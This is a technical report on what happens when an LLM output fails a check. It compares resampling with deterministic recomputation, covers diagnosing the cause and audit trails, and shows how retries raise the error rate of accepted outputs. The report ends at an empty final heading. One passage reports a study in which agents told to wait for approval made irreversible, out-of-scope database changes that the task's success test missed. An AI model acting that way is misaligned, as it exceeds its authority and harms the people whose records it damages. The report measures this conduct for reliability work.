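# When an AI output fails a check: drawing a new sample or recomputing, and what each does to the audit trail

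## Two ways to try again after a failed check

Many software systems now give part of their work to a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Before using an output, they run a check that accepts or rejects it. The check may be a schema that lists the fields a reply must have, a unit test for generated code, a simple rule, or a second model acting as judge. When an output fails, the system usually asks the model again.

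Resampling means asking the model again with new randomness, so that it draws another answer from the range it could give. Recomputation means running the original computation again from a recorded starting point with the same randomness, so an intact system must return the same answer, even if it is wrong. Both look like a second call to a model from outside, but they differ in which errors they can correct and in what they leave behind for someone who later has to work out why the system accepted an answer.

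### How a model draws an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A token with logit u_i gets probability exp(u_i) divided by the sum of exp(u_j) over all tokens j. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

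The program running the model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all". Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up in about a third of draws. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. A different early pick therefore changes the input to every later step, so two answers that first differ by a single token can end up very different.

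Temperature is a number τ that adjusts the token probabilities before sampling. The program divides each logit by τ and applies softmax to the result. In the four-word case, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while τ = 100 gives each of the four words 0.25. As τ approaches 0, the top token takes nearly all the probability, so greedy decoding is also called temperature 0. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that plain random sampling picks odd, rare tokens too often, so most practical settings lie between the two.

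The pick uses random numbers. Software normally gets these from a generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, uses a given seed to set the random states of Python's built-in generator and two numerical libraries.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampling function for SGLang, another open-source program of this kind. The function uses the seed to compute a noise value for each token, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the largest sum. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes the function pick each token with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose a seed yields noise of 0.2, 1.1, −0.3 and 0.5 for the four words above. The sums are 1.4, 2.0,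 −0.2 and 0.0, so the function picks "the". A different seed may well produce "all", but the original seed produces "the" again as long as the logits stay the same.

### An invoice that does not add up

For example, in a system that reads supplier invoices, the model receives a scanned page and returns the line items and the total, and the check compares the sum of the items with the total. One invoice lists 240.00, 185.50 and 74.50, with a total of 500.00. The model swaps two digits in the second item, returning 158.50, and gets everything else right. The items now add up to 473.00, so the check rejects the output.

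Resampling sends the same page and prompt again. Whether it helps depends on how likely the model is to repeat the misreading. A smudge might leave the model with a 0.7 chance of writing 185.50 and a 0.3 chance of writing 158.50. If so, the first draw was unlucky and the second will probably be right. On a worse scan, those chances might be 0.02 and 0.98, and new draws will mostly repeat the error. The new draw may also keep 158.50 but give the total as 473.00, so the items add up and the check passes a wrong output, which is called a false acceptance.

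Repeated draws can help diagnose a failure as well as get past the check. tianpan.co's *The Bug You Can't Reproduce Because the Model Picked a Different Token* (2026) notes that a team on a vendor's service usually cannot re-run an exact failure, but can capture the complete input, draw from the same distribution many times and measure the failure rate. For the invoice, twenty draws would do much to distinguish the smudge from the hopeless scan.

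Recomputation needs everything that fixed the result: the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the code, the numerical settings, the prompt, the context, the seed and the results of any tools the model called. In this report, "boundary condition" means that whole list. The phrase comes from differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes from point to point. Such an equation usually has infinitely many solutions until someone supplies values at the edges. For instance, the steady temperature along a uniform metal rod obeys u″(x) = 0, which every straight line satisfies. Holding one end of a rod of length 1 at 20 degrees and the other at 80 leaves only u(x) = 20 + 60x. The borrowing is loose, since weights and code correspond to the equation more than to its edges, and the term is not established in computing.

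When the invoice call is rerun from its boundary condition, the model returns 158.50 and the check fails again. Every further rerun would give the same result.

Recomputation shows whether the answer follows from the recorded inputs, but it does not correct a wrong answer. If the second run returns 158.50, the misreading came from this model, page and seed. If it returns 185.50, either the record leaves out something that mattered or something has changed since, such as the weights, the image file or perhaps the record itself. Neither result shows which figure is printed on the page.

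To change the result, someone must change a recorded input, for example by rescanning the page at a higher resolution, rewording the prompt, or changing the seed. If the seed is recorded, resampling is the same computation with one input changed, and readers can see from the audit trail why the two answers differ. Without the seed, the trail holds two different answers to an identical request and nothing to explain the difference.

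A developer who means to resample can end up recomputing instead. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the program's deterministic mode uses a sampling seed of 42 unless the caller sets another. A retry loop that sends the identical request to a server in this mode will get the same rejected output each time until it reaches its retry cap, the largest number of attempts the system allows.

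In everyday speech, "recompute the total" means adding up the figures with ordinary code, a fixed computation that doesn't involve a model. If the supplier sends a structured data file along with the scan, a short program can read the three amounts from the file and add them to get 500.00. Unlike a rerun of the model call, this can reveal an error in the model's output and supply the right value, because it calculates the total independently of the model. However, the program has to start from source data. If it adds up the line items the model returned, it gets 473.00, because one of those items is wrong even though the addition is correct.

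### Random and repeatable are different things

Results can be repeatable even when sampling is random, and they are not always repeatable at temperature 0. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding always generates the same string if the context and the probabilistic model are the same. On a real server, those conditions fail to hold more often than one would expect.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a model with openly available weights, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The main reason is that a request's arithmetic can shift slightly with the number of other requests the server processes at the same time. The researchers then switched to batch-invariant calculation routines,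 which give a request the same numerical result however many others are processed with it, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

Sampling can also be repeatable. LMSYS combined such routines with the seeded noise described above, so the same inputs and seed always produce the same sample, even above temperature 0. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* gives an example with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42, where the output stays the same regardless of the batch's size or order.

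Hosted services usually offer less. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists the seed as a beta feature. The company makes a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and parameters, but does not guarantee it. The reply can include a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which lets a caller detect when the configuration has changed. Even when the seed, parameters and fingerprint all match, OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says only that outputs will "mostly" be identical.

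| | The same request returns the same text | The same request may return different text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (temperature 0) | Batch-invariant routines: 1 text in 1,000 runs (Thinking Machines Lab) | Ordinary routines: 80 texts in 1,000 runs (Thinking Machines Lab) |
| Sampling (temperature above 0) | Fixed seed and batch-invariant routines (LMSYS, vLLM) | No seed, or a seed that the service honours only on a best-effort basis (OpenAI) |

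Which cell a system falls in depends partly on controls that vendors can withdraw. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the seed is being phased out of the older interface and is missing from the newer one, though this is not an official announcement. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many vendors' models, reports that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the caller sends, and the request succeeds without an error. A log entry of "temperature 0" for such a call records a requested setting that had no effect on the result, and it would mislead an auditor who took it as part of the boundary condition.

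Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against pursuing repeatability by default. They say that a language model is a distribution over answers, and that collapsing it to one canonical answer per prompt hides how uncertain the model is and how often it fails. They report that rare but dangerous replies turn up only when one samples many times, and they prefer stable distributions to identical outputs. This seems a good argument against judging a model by its greedy output. On the smudged invoice page, greedy decoding returns 185.50 every time, which doesn't reveal the 0.3 chance of error. It is a much weaker argument against repeatability. Joshi and colleagues list the absence of sampling among the requirements for bit-for-bit identical output, but sampling with a fixed seed can be repeatable too. An engineer can run the invoice under a hundred different seeds,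 see the spread of answers, and still be able to reproduce each one.

Their paper also raises the question of whether the input includes the hardware, the software versions and the other requests in the batch, which anyone who claims "same input, same output" has to settle. They take the user's view, in which only the prompt counts. Recomputation needs a broader definition, so anything that can alter the result belongs in the boundary condition unless engineers have removed its influence, as batch-invariant routines do for the other requests.

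### Reproducible, auditable, correct

A result is reproducible if rerunning the computation from the same boundary condition returns it. A system is auditable to the degree that an outsider can establish from the record what it did and why it accepted an output. For the invoice, an output is correct if it matches what is printed on the page. Each of these properties can occur without the others, though people often speak as if one implied the rest.

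A company runs the model on its own machine with fixed weights, batch-invariant routines and a fixed seed, so the model returns 158.50 for the page on every run. That figure is wrong and fails the check, but a clerk accepts it anyway. The result is reproducible, but the company keeps no record of the attempts or of the clerk's decision, so an outsider has nothing to examine.

A second company uses a hosted model and stores the page, the prompt, every reply and every check result. In the first logged attempt, the items added up to 473.00 but the total was 500.00. In the second, the model changed the total to 473.00 and the invoice passed. An outsider can see from the log exactly how a wrong invoice got through, although nobody can make the model produce those replies again.

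At a third company, the model misreads the page twice and reads it correctly on the third draw. The system keeps only the last output. The figures are correct, but no one can regenerate them or find out that two earlier attempts were rejected.

*Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* sets a stricter standard, record-determinism, which requires the record to fully determine the outcome. The standard allows randomness only if the record captures every source of it. The second company would fail, since its prompt and page do not determine the reply. Whether that matters depends on what the auditor has to establish. Stored replies and check results are enough to explain why the system accepted the invoice. To establish that the model produced those replies, rather than someone writing them into the log afterwards, the auditor needs either a computation that can be run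 again or some other evidence of where the replies came from.

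## Finding the cause of a failure before trying again

When an output fails a check, the fault may lie in the output, the test, the input or the machine, and drawing a new sample helps with only some of these. Retrying can also destroy evidence, for example when a system overwrites the rejected output with the next one.

### Five causes of a failed check

An invoice can fail the sum check for five reasons. The first is a transient machine or network fault, such as a connection that drops halfway through the reply or a chip that miscalculates once. It will probably be gone next time. The second is an unlucky draw, which is a wrong answer from a model that usually reads the page correctly. On the smudged page, for example, the model had a 0.3 chance of answering 158.50. The third is a systematic model error, which recurs in nearly every draw even though the page is clear. A model might, for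 instance, always leave out a delivery charge printed below the table.

Even a perfect reading of an invoice may fail the check if the input or specification is faulty. The supplier may have added up the total wrongly, or the prompt may ask only for items and a total when the invoice also has a discount. The scan may also be unreadable. If the check itself is faulty, it can reject a correct output. Many programs store amounts in binary floating point, where 0.10 + 0.20 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a check for exact equality rejects a correct invoice for 0.30.

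The mix of causes varies a lot between systems. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each. In 268 of the 876 model-task pairs (30.6%), the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When a model left out a required step in a failed run, it often carried out that step in another run of the same task. For 10 of the 12 models, this was true of more than half of the omitted steps, so these omissions look more like chance than inability.

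*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found nearly the opposite with a small coding agent. The agent attempted 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times each and never solved 59% of them. The time limit stopped only 0.4% of the unsuccessful runs, while in 93% the agent submitted a patch that failed the tests. A retry loop would have wasted most of its attempts on these tasks.

Some apparent model errors may come from gaps in the instructions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 experimental set-ups five times each and found that, on every task, the information given to the agent affected results more than the choice of model did. Even so, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between runs of the same set-up.

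Error messages don't reliably show the cause of a failure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which all 30 runs began by requesting page 0 of some records. The simulated service numbered its pages from 1, so it rejected the request every time, but it labeled the error "retry: true", just as it did for transient faults. An agent that trusted the label and repeated the call would get the same rejection.

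### Three tests, in order

The easiest test is to rerun the check on the stored output, without generating a new one. If the output now passes, either the check is unstable or the stored output differs from what the check originally received. Unstable checks can include a second model used as a judge and a unit test that depends on timing.

If the output fails again, the check may still be wrong. The floating-point check, for example, rejects the 0.30 invoice every time. To expose a consistent fault, someone has to run the check on an answer known to be right. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to building tasks for AI agents, recommends running the known solution in the task's own environment and checking the test results.

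The next test is to recompute from the boundary condition, which requires a repeatable model call and so excludes most hosted services. If the result matches the stored output, a transient fault in the model call is unlikely. If it differs, a few more reruns, preferably on other hardware, help explain why. Reruns that agree with each other but not with the stored output suggest a transient fault in the original run or an input that has changed since, while disagreement among the reruns suggests that the boundary condition is incomplete or the hardware is unstable. A team using a hosted service has to rely on indirect signs, such as an error code or a reply that breaks off in the middle of a number.

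The last test is to draw a fixed number of new samples, say 20, changing only the seed. The number has to be fixed in advance because a loop that stops at the first pass will, if it runs long enough, end in a pass whether the failure rate is 5% or 80%. The original failure should be left out of the count because it is why this page is being examined. The seeds must also differ, because reusing a server's default seed would produce 20 copies of one draw, which would look like a systematic error.

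If few of the new draws fail, the original failure was probably due to chance. If nearly all fail, the model is making a systematic error or the input or specification is faulty, and more draws will not show which. *Good Benchmarks* suggests running trials in batches of five and looking at what the failures have in common, and it treats several agents reaching the same wrong answer as a warning sign. If 20 draws give identical readings of an invoice, the supplier might have added it up wrongly, but a model that consistently misreads the page would give the same result, so someone has to look at the page.

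| Check rerun on the stored output | Recomputation | New samples | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Not needed yet | Not needed yet | Unstable check, or a stored output that differs from the one first checked |
| Fails, and a known right answer fails too | Not needed yet | Not needed yet | Faulty check |
| Fails | Reruns agree with each other but differ from the stored output | Not needed yet | Transient fault, or an input that has changed since |
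| Fails | Reruns differ from each other | Wait until the difference is explained | Incomplete boundary condition or unstable hardware |
| Fails | Same output | Few fail | Unlucky draw |
| Fails | Same output | Nearly all fail, but a person reading the page gets figures that pass | Systematic model error |
| Fails | Same output | Nearly all fail, and a person cannot get figures that pass either | Faulty input or specification |

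The table is a simplification, since a failure can have two causes at once and a result such as 10 failures in 20 fits neither of the simple descriptions. Recording a cause for each failure is still useful because different causes call for different treatment. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) does this in an evaluation of AI agents. When the test set-up decided the outcome of a run, the researchers reran it on a clean account. When two graders disagreed or a check could not run, they marked the criterion inconclusive. When an agent never wrote the email that a task depended on, they kept that result as the agent's own outcome.

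### Recovery blocks and faults that vanish

Software engineers have dealt with failed checks for decades. Brian Randell introduced the recovery block in a 1975 paper (Randell and Xu, 2025, *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*). It was meant to cope with errors from flaws left in a system's design as well as occasional hardware malfunctions (Randell, 1978, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of the 1975 paper).

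*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, describes the recovery block, which contains a main program, one or more alternates that do the same job differently, and an acceptance test. The system runs the main program and then the test. If the program crashes, exceeds its time limit or fails the test, the system restores the state from just before the program started and runs the next alternate. If every alternate fails, the block fails and recovery moves to the block around it. To avoid copying the entire state, the system saves each variable's old value just before a program first changes it.

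Melliar-Smith gives the example of a sorting program whose test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. This takes less work than checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input, but a program that turned 1, 4, 4 into 2, 3, 4 would pass.

Recovery blocks do not diagnose a failure before trying again. Melliar-Smith says diagnosis is neither necessary nor possible within the block, because restoring the state removes every effect of the faulty program. A detailed log can keep the evidence for later analysis, including evidence of rejections that turn out to be caused by a faulty test. An AI system that has to answer within seconds could also retry first and diagnose later, provided it stores the data needed for the three tests before it retries.

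This approach depends on the alternates failing independently. Melliar-Smith distinguishes random coding errors, with rate f, from design errors that affect every alternate and the test as well, with rate F. If the test misses a share g of the random errors, then in the simplest case, without nested blocks, the rate of undetected errors falls from about f + F to about gf + F. With f at 1%, F at 0.1% and g at 10%, the rate falls from 1.1% to 0.2%, and half of the remaining errors are shared design errors. Resampling uses the same model, prompt and page each time, so its attempts share far more faults than separately written programs should, which makes diagnosis more important than it was for recovery blocks.

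Jim Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, distinguishes Bohrbugs, which return on every retry, from Heisenbugs, which usually vanish. A Heisenbug depends on temporary conditions, such as timing or a shortage of storage, and a retry succeeds when those conditions have changed slightly. Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, conjectured that most faults in production software are Heisenbugs.

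Gray's evidence came from the error logs of the spooler, a system program, on several dozen Tandem systems. When one spooler process detected a fault and stopped, a partner process retried the operation. Only 1 of 132 software faults came back on the retry. Gray says this was the one experiment he did, and he explains the result by noting that reviews, testing and months of use had already removed most of the bugs that cause a failure every time. Nothing comparable removes the inputs on which a language model always fails, and the small coding agent left many tasks unsolved, so there is reason not to expect Gray's ratio for language models.

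A language model's error can behave like both kinds of bug. The misreading of the smudged page disappears in most new draws, like a Heisenbug, but returns on every recomputation, like a Bohrbug. An engineer who calls a failure "reproducible" should therefore say whether the seed stayed the same.

### Repeating a computation to find faulty hardware

Recomputation has been most useful for finding faults in the training of large models. A damaged chip can return a wrong number without an error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that such events were rare on any one machine, but that Google expected them to affect training every week or two at Gemini's scale. Google had made its training system fully deterministic, so engineers could replay a computation and treat a different result as evidence of a fault. Without determinism, ordinary variation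 between runs could have explained the difference.

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that finding the faulty machine could take many hours on earlier large runs. The newer system finds a failing chip within a few minutes by immediately repeating any training step with suspicious measurements and comparing checksums to see where the two runs diverged. The checksums are short numbers computed from each chip's intermediate results. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption, or about 15 steps in every 100,000. The suspicious measurements in the other 94% had some other cause, so an alarm alone was weak evidence of a broken chip.

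*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the checksums matter because a rerun alone shows that something went wrong but not where. It adds that a fault can also occur in the verifying calculation. A chip with a permanent defect might produce the same error twice, which is a good reason to run the second computation on different hardware.

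Replaying only suspicious steps will miss some corruption. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the errors causing the largest immediate deviation are not always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. When a detector flags a step, repeating it can also repair the result. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that recomputing the latest training step limited the damage in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. This works because the inputs were sound and only the calculation went wrong.

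### Estimating a failure rate from repeated draws

Suppose 20 new draws for each of two pages give 1 failure on the first page and 19 on the second. The observed failure rates are 5% and 95%, but both are uncertain. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval excludes any failure rate so low or so high that a count at least as extreme as the one observed would occur less than 2.5% of the time. It runs from 0.1% to 24.9% for 1 failure and from 75.1% to 99.9% for 19. These intervals do not overlap, so 20 draws are plenty to tell the pages apart, although they give only a rough idea of either rate. Six failures in 20, the expected count for the smudged page, would give an interval of 11.9% to 54.3%.

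If no draw fails, the failure rate may still be above zero. With a true failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 draws without a failure, the bound is 13.9% (3/n gives 15%), and it takes about 300 such draws to lower it to 1%. The approximation is poor for small n. At n = 5, it gives 60% instead of 45.1%.

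The same arithmetic applies when a model fails every run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* notes that a task solved in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of remaining unsolved after eight runs. The unmodified agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. In eight further runs of each of those 83 tasks, modified agents solved 7 at least once. The study does not credit the modifications, since a few such successes would be expected without any change.

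These formulas count rejections by the check, which may differ from errors in the output. They also assume that the draws are independent and that the model and input stay the same. If a vendor updates the model partway through, the draws mix two failure rates.

### What a single run misses

Many teams test a task once and treat a clean run as evidence that the system is safe on it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often that evidence is misleading for agents that can change a company's records. The study covered 2,128 runs of nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT software. Most tasks had 8 or 16 runs per model, and some models had 32 on the main task. Each run started with a fresh database. A fixed program then compared the database with its original state and counted any irreversible change outside the task's scope as damage.

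In the main task, the agent had to stop and wait for approval before making a change. Llama 3.3 70B caused damage in 12 of 16 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 12 of 32, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32. Llama's rate was the highest of any model on any task.

Across the 13 model-task pairs that produced damage in the development phase, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. The figure was 57.5% for models that Khurdi did not test until the protocol was final. This second figure comes from only 5 pairs, below the preset minimum of 8, and Khurdi calls it underpowered. It may still be the better guide, because Khurdi calibrated the tasks on the development models and the records from that phase are incomplete. Opus 4.6 had a damage rate of about 16%, so an auditor would need roughly 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

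The paper's title claims more than the data can support for tasks in general. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage often and at intermediate rates, and ran them all in one simulated environment. None of the 5 damage-producing pairs in the final test failed every time, but by the exact formula above, up to 45.1% of such pairs could still fail every time. The results don't conflict with those for the coding agent that never solved most of its tasks, because failing to solve a task is different from causing damage. A team still needs to measure its own mix of occasional and consistent failures.

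Khurdi also found a serious fault in the simulated environment's own test of success, which checked only the database columns relevant to the goal. The test passed 18 of the 20 damaging runs that the final-test models made on the main task, because the damage was in other columns. Rerunning the test on the stored result would have produced the same wrong verdict each time.

### When a retry succeeds

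A retry that passes shows that the system can produce an acceptable output for this input, but it is little evidence of how often it will. With n = 1, the exact formula gives an upper 95% bound of 95% on the failure rate, so the model could still fail on this input most of the time. The check may also have accepted a bad output.

Even when the new output is right, the cause of the failure usually remains. The smudged page still has a 0.3 chance of being misread the next time someone processes it. In Gray's spooler logs, the faults that vanished came from bugs that were still in the code. Google removes a chip from the training job once replay has identified it as faulty, because a chip that fails intermittently may calculate correctly on the next step and fail again later.

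Retries can also hide a problem from the people running the system. If each attempt on a smudged page fails independently with probability 0.3, three attempts all fail only 2.7% of the time. A dashboard that counts only final outcomes would show a 2.7% failure rate for these pages, even though the model fails on 30% of first attempts.

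## How repeated sampling changes the error rate of accepted outputs

A retry loop uses the first output that passes the check. The number of attempts affects how long the system takes and how often it gives up. It also affects how many of the accepted outputs are wrong, because most checks let some wrong outputs through.

### One invoice, many attempts

Three probabilities describe a single invoice. Let p be the chance that a draw is correct, s the chance that a correct draw passes the check, and f the chance that a wrong draw passes. A draw passes either because it is correct and the check accepts it, or because it is wrong and the check accepts it anyway. The acceptance rate is therefore

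a = ps + (1 − p)f

and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

(1 − p)f / a.

If the draws are independent, all K attempts fail the check with probability (1 − a)^K, so the loop accepts an output within K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − a)^K.

The wrong share doesn't depend on K, because a rejected attempt leaves the page, the model and the check unchanged. The first draw and the fiftieth are equally likely to be wrong if they pass. For one invoice, more attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted output, but not the chance that an accepted output is right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for a check that passes every correct output, and shows that the wrong share rises as p falls.

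The odds that an accepted output is correct are p/(1 − p) multiplied by s/f, where p is the share of draws that are correct, s is the share of correct outputs that pass the check, and f is the share of wrong outputs that pass. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, passing the check multiplies the odds by 9.5. If the model reads a page correctly in 90% of draws, the odds rise from 9:1 to 85.5:1, so 1.2% of accepted outputs are wrong. If it reads a page correctly in only 5% of draws, the same check raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:2, so two thirds of the accepted outputs for that page are wrong.

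The formulas also cover an invoice that the supplier added up wrongly. A correct reading always fails the sum check, so s = 0 and every output that passes is wrong. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.10, the acceptance rate is 1%. A loop capped at three attempts accepts a reading about 3% of the time and sends the other invoices to a person. An unlimited loop always ends by accepting a wrong reading, after 100 draws on average.

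Errors add up when one accepted output feeds the next step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a chain of sample-and-check loops and divides failure into running out of attempts and accepting a wrong result. More attempts reduce only the chance of running out, so they cannot by themselves guarantee a target failure rate if wrong accepted results already reach it. If 1.2% of accepted results are wrong at each step, a ten-step chain has an 11% chance of including at least one wrong result.

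### A mixture of easy and hard invoices

Real workloads contain cases of different difficulty. Suppose 80% of a company's invoices are easy (p = 0.9) and 20% are hard (p = 0.05), with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 for both. The formulas, applied to each group and added up, give these results:

| Retry cap | Invoices with an accepted output | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 3.7% |
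| 2 | 84% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 87% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 96% | 11.9% |
| None | 100% | 14.3% |

Within each group, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong stays the same at every retry cap. The overall share rises because retries raise the proportion of hard invoices in the accepted pool. After one attempt, the check has accepted 86.5% of the easy invoices but only 14% of the hard ones, so hard invoices make up just 4% of the pool. With unlimited retries, every invoice is eventually accepted, and hard invoices make up 20%.

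Hard invoices make up 61% of the invoices that need a second attempt and 91% of those that need a third. An output accepted on the first attempt is wrong 3.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% on the second and 42% on the third, so an auditor can learn a good deal from the attempt number about how far to trust a result.

Retries increase the number of correct invoices the system accepts, but they also increase the number of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 invoices, the system accepts 694 correct and 27 wrong with one attempt, 813 correct and 58 wrong with a cap of three attempts, and 857 correct and 143 wrong with no cap. Removing the cap of three adds about 130 accepted invoices, of which about 85 are wrong.

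A team can detect such a mixture without knowing which outputs are correct. In this example, the check accepts 72% of first attempts, 42% of second attempts and 21% of third attempts. If all the invoices were equally difficult, the rate would stay the same. A falling rate is therefore a warning that the later acceptances come from harder cases. To find out how many of them are wrong, someone has to compare a sample of outputs with the pages.

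The sample should include outputs from later attempts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) notes that, with unlimited resampling, the correctness of accepted outputs converges to the check's precision (the share of accepted outputs that are correct). For a mixture of cases, this holds only for the average of each case's precision. In the invoice example, precision is 96.3% on first attempts alone, but with unlimited retries 85.7% of accepted outputs are correct.

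A stricter check helps, but it doesn't fully offset the effect of unlimited retries. If f falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the wrong share under unlimited retries falls from 14.3% to 5.9%, which is still higher than the 3.7% from a single attempt with the weaker check. Lowering s has a much smaller effect. If the check passes only 80% of correct outputs and f stays at 0.10, the wrong share under unlimited retries rises from 14.3% to 15.2%.

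### Code that passes incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an early demonstration of this effect, using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests for these tasks miss many bugs. The paper used those tests as the check, and counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more. For example, one HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The program passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

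The researchers drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and this relationship was roughly linear across several model families. A weak model cannot match a strong one, however many programs it draws, if its accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first draws. Several of the models fell short of GPT-4o by this measure.

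The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. For 70 of 150 tasks on HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 on MBPP+, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) has since replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false acceptances on both benchmarks and on CodeContests.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when errors are penalized. They scored a correct accepted program as 1, a wrong one as minus the penalty, and a task with no accepted program as 0. They replayed the 200 stored programs for each task in 1,000 random orders. With a penalty of 4, the best cap on attempts was 5 or lower for all four models they plotted, even though they deducted nothing for each attempt. With a high enough penalty, the best cap was 0, meaning the model was not worth using.

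They explain this the same way as in the invoice example, by the fact that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. Their two-group model, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, has 58% easy tasks (p = 0.87) and 42% hard tasks (p = 0.13), with s = 1 and f = 0.25. With these values, the formulas above give an error rate among accepted outputs of about 16% after one attempt and 28% with unlimited retries.

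The same reasoning gives the best cap on attempts for the invoices. A first attempt is 26 times as likely to end in a correct acceptance as in a false one. For invoices that reach a second attempt, the ratio is 5.8, and for a third it is 1.4. If a wrong invoice costs four times what a correct one is worth, the system should stop after two attempts. This calculation, like the researchers' own, treats an unanswered case as costing nothing, but in practice a person usually has to deal with it. Including that cost would justify more attempts.

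The ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any check with f above 0, but the result about the cap is less general. The best cap depends on the penalty, which varies by application, and the researchers do not say what a realistic penalty would be. The rate of false acceptances also climbed steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best caps at low penalties were much higher. The researchers could not explain the difference. The models are old and the tasks short, so the figure of 5 shouldn't be carried over to a current system.

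### False acceptances and false rejections

False acceptances do the most harm when the model rarely succeeds. When p is small and s is close to 1, the two terms in the acceptance rate are roughly p and f, so if f equals p, about half the accepted outputs are wrong. A false acceptance rate of 5% might be harmless for a model that is right 90% of the time, but not for one that is right only 5% of the time.

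Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested this with stored answers to mathematics, coding and formal-proof problems. On the four hardest workloads, the models were right in 1% to 9% of draws on average. Bae added errors to an otherwise perfect check and allowed an average of 16 attempts per problem. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, most of the problems that the model had no real chance of solving left the queue with a wrong answer. This agrees with the formula, which gives a problem with p = 0 a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of a false acceptance within 16 attempts.

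Bae mainly studied a method for steering attempts towards the problems a model can solve. A false acceptance rate of 2% removed about 40% of the method's benefit and 5% removed almost all of it, while a false rejection rate of 20% made little difference. False acceptances do more harm because they end the search with a wrong answer, whereas a problem whose correct answer is rejected goes back into the queue for another attempt.

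That reassurance about false rejections holds only if they occur at random. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write programs that check the work of AI agents. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of 222 such programs, depending on the experimental condition, rejected every output for their task and produced more than 93% of all false rejections. For a task with a check like that, s and f are both 0 and every retry is wasted. An average s of 0.95 can mean that each correct output has a 95% chance of passing, or that 5% of cases can never pass. A team can distinguish these by running the diagnostic test with a known correct answer for each type of case.

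### Where resampling still pays

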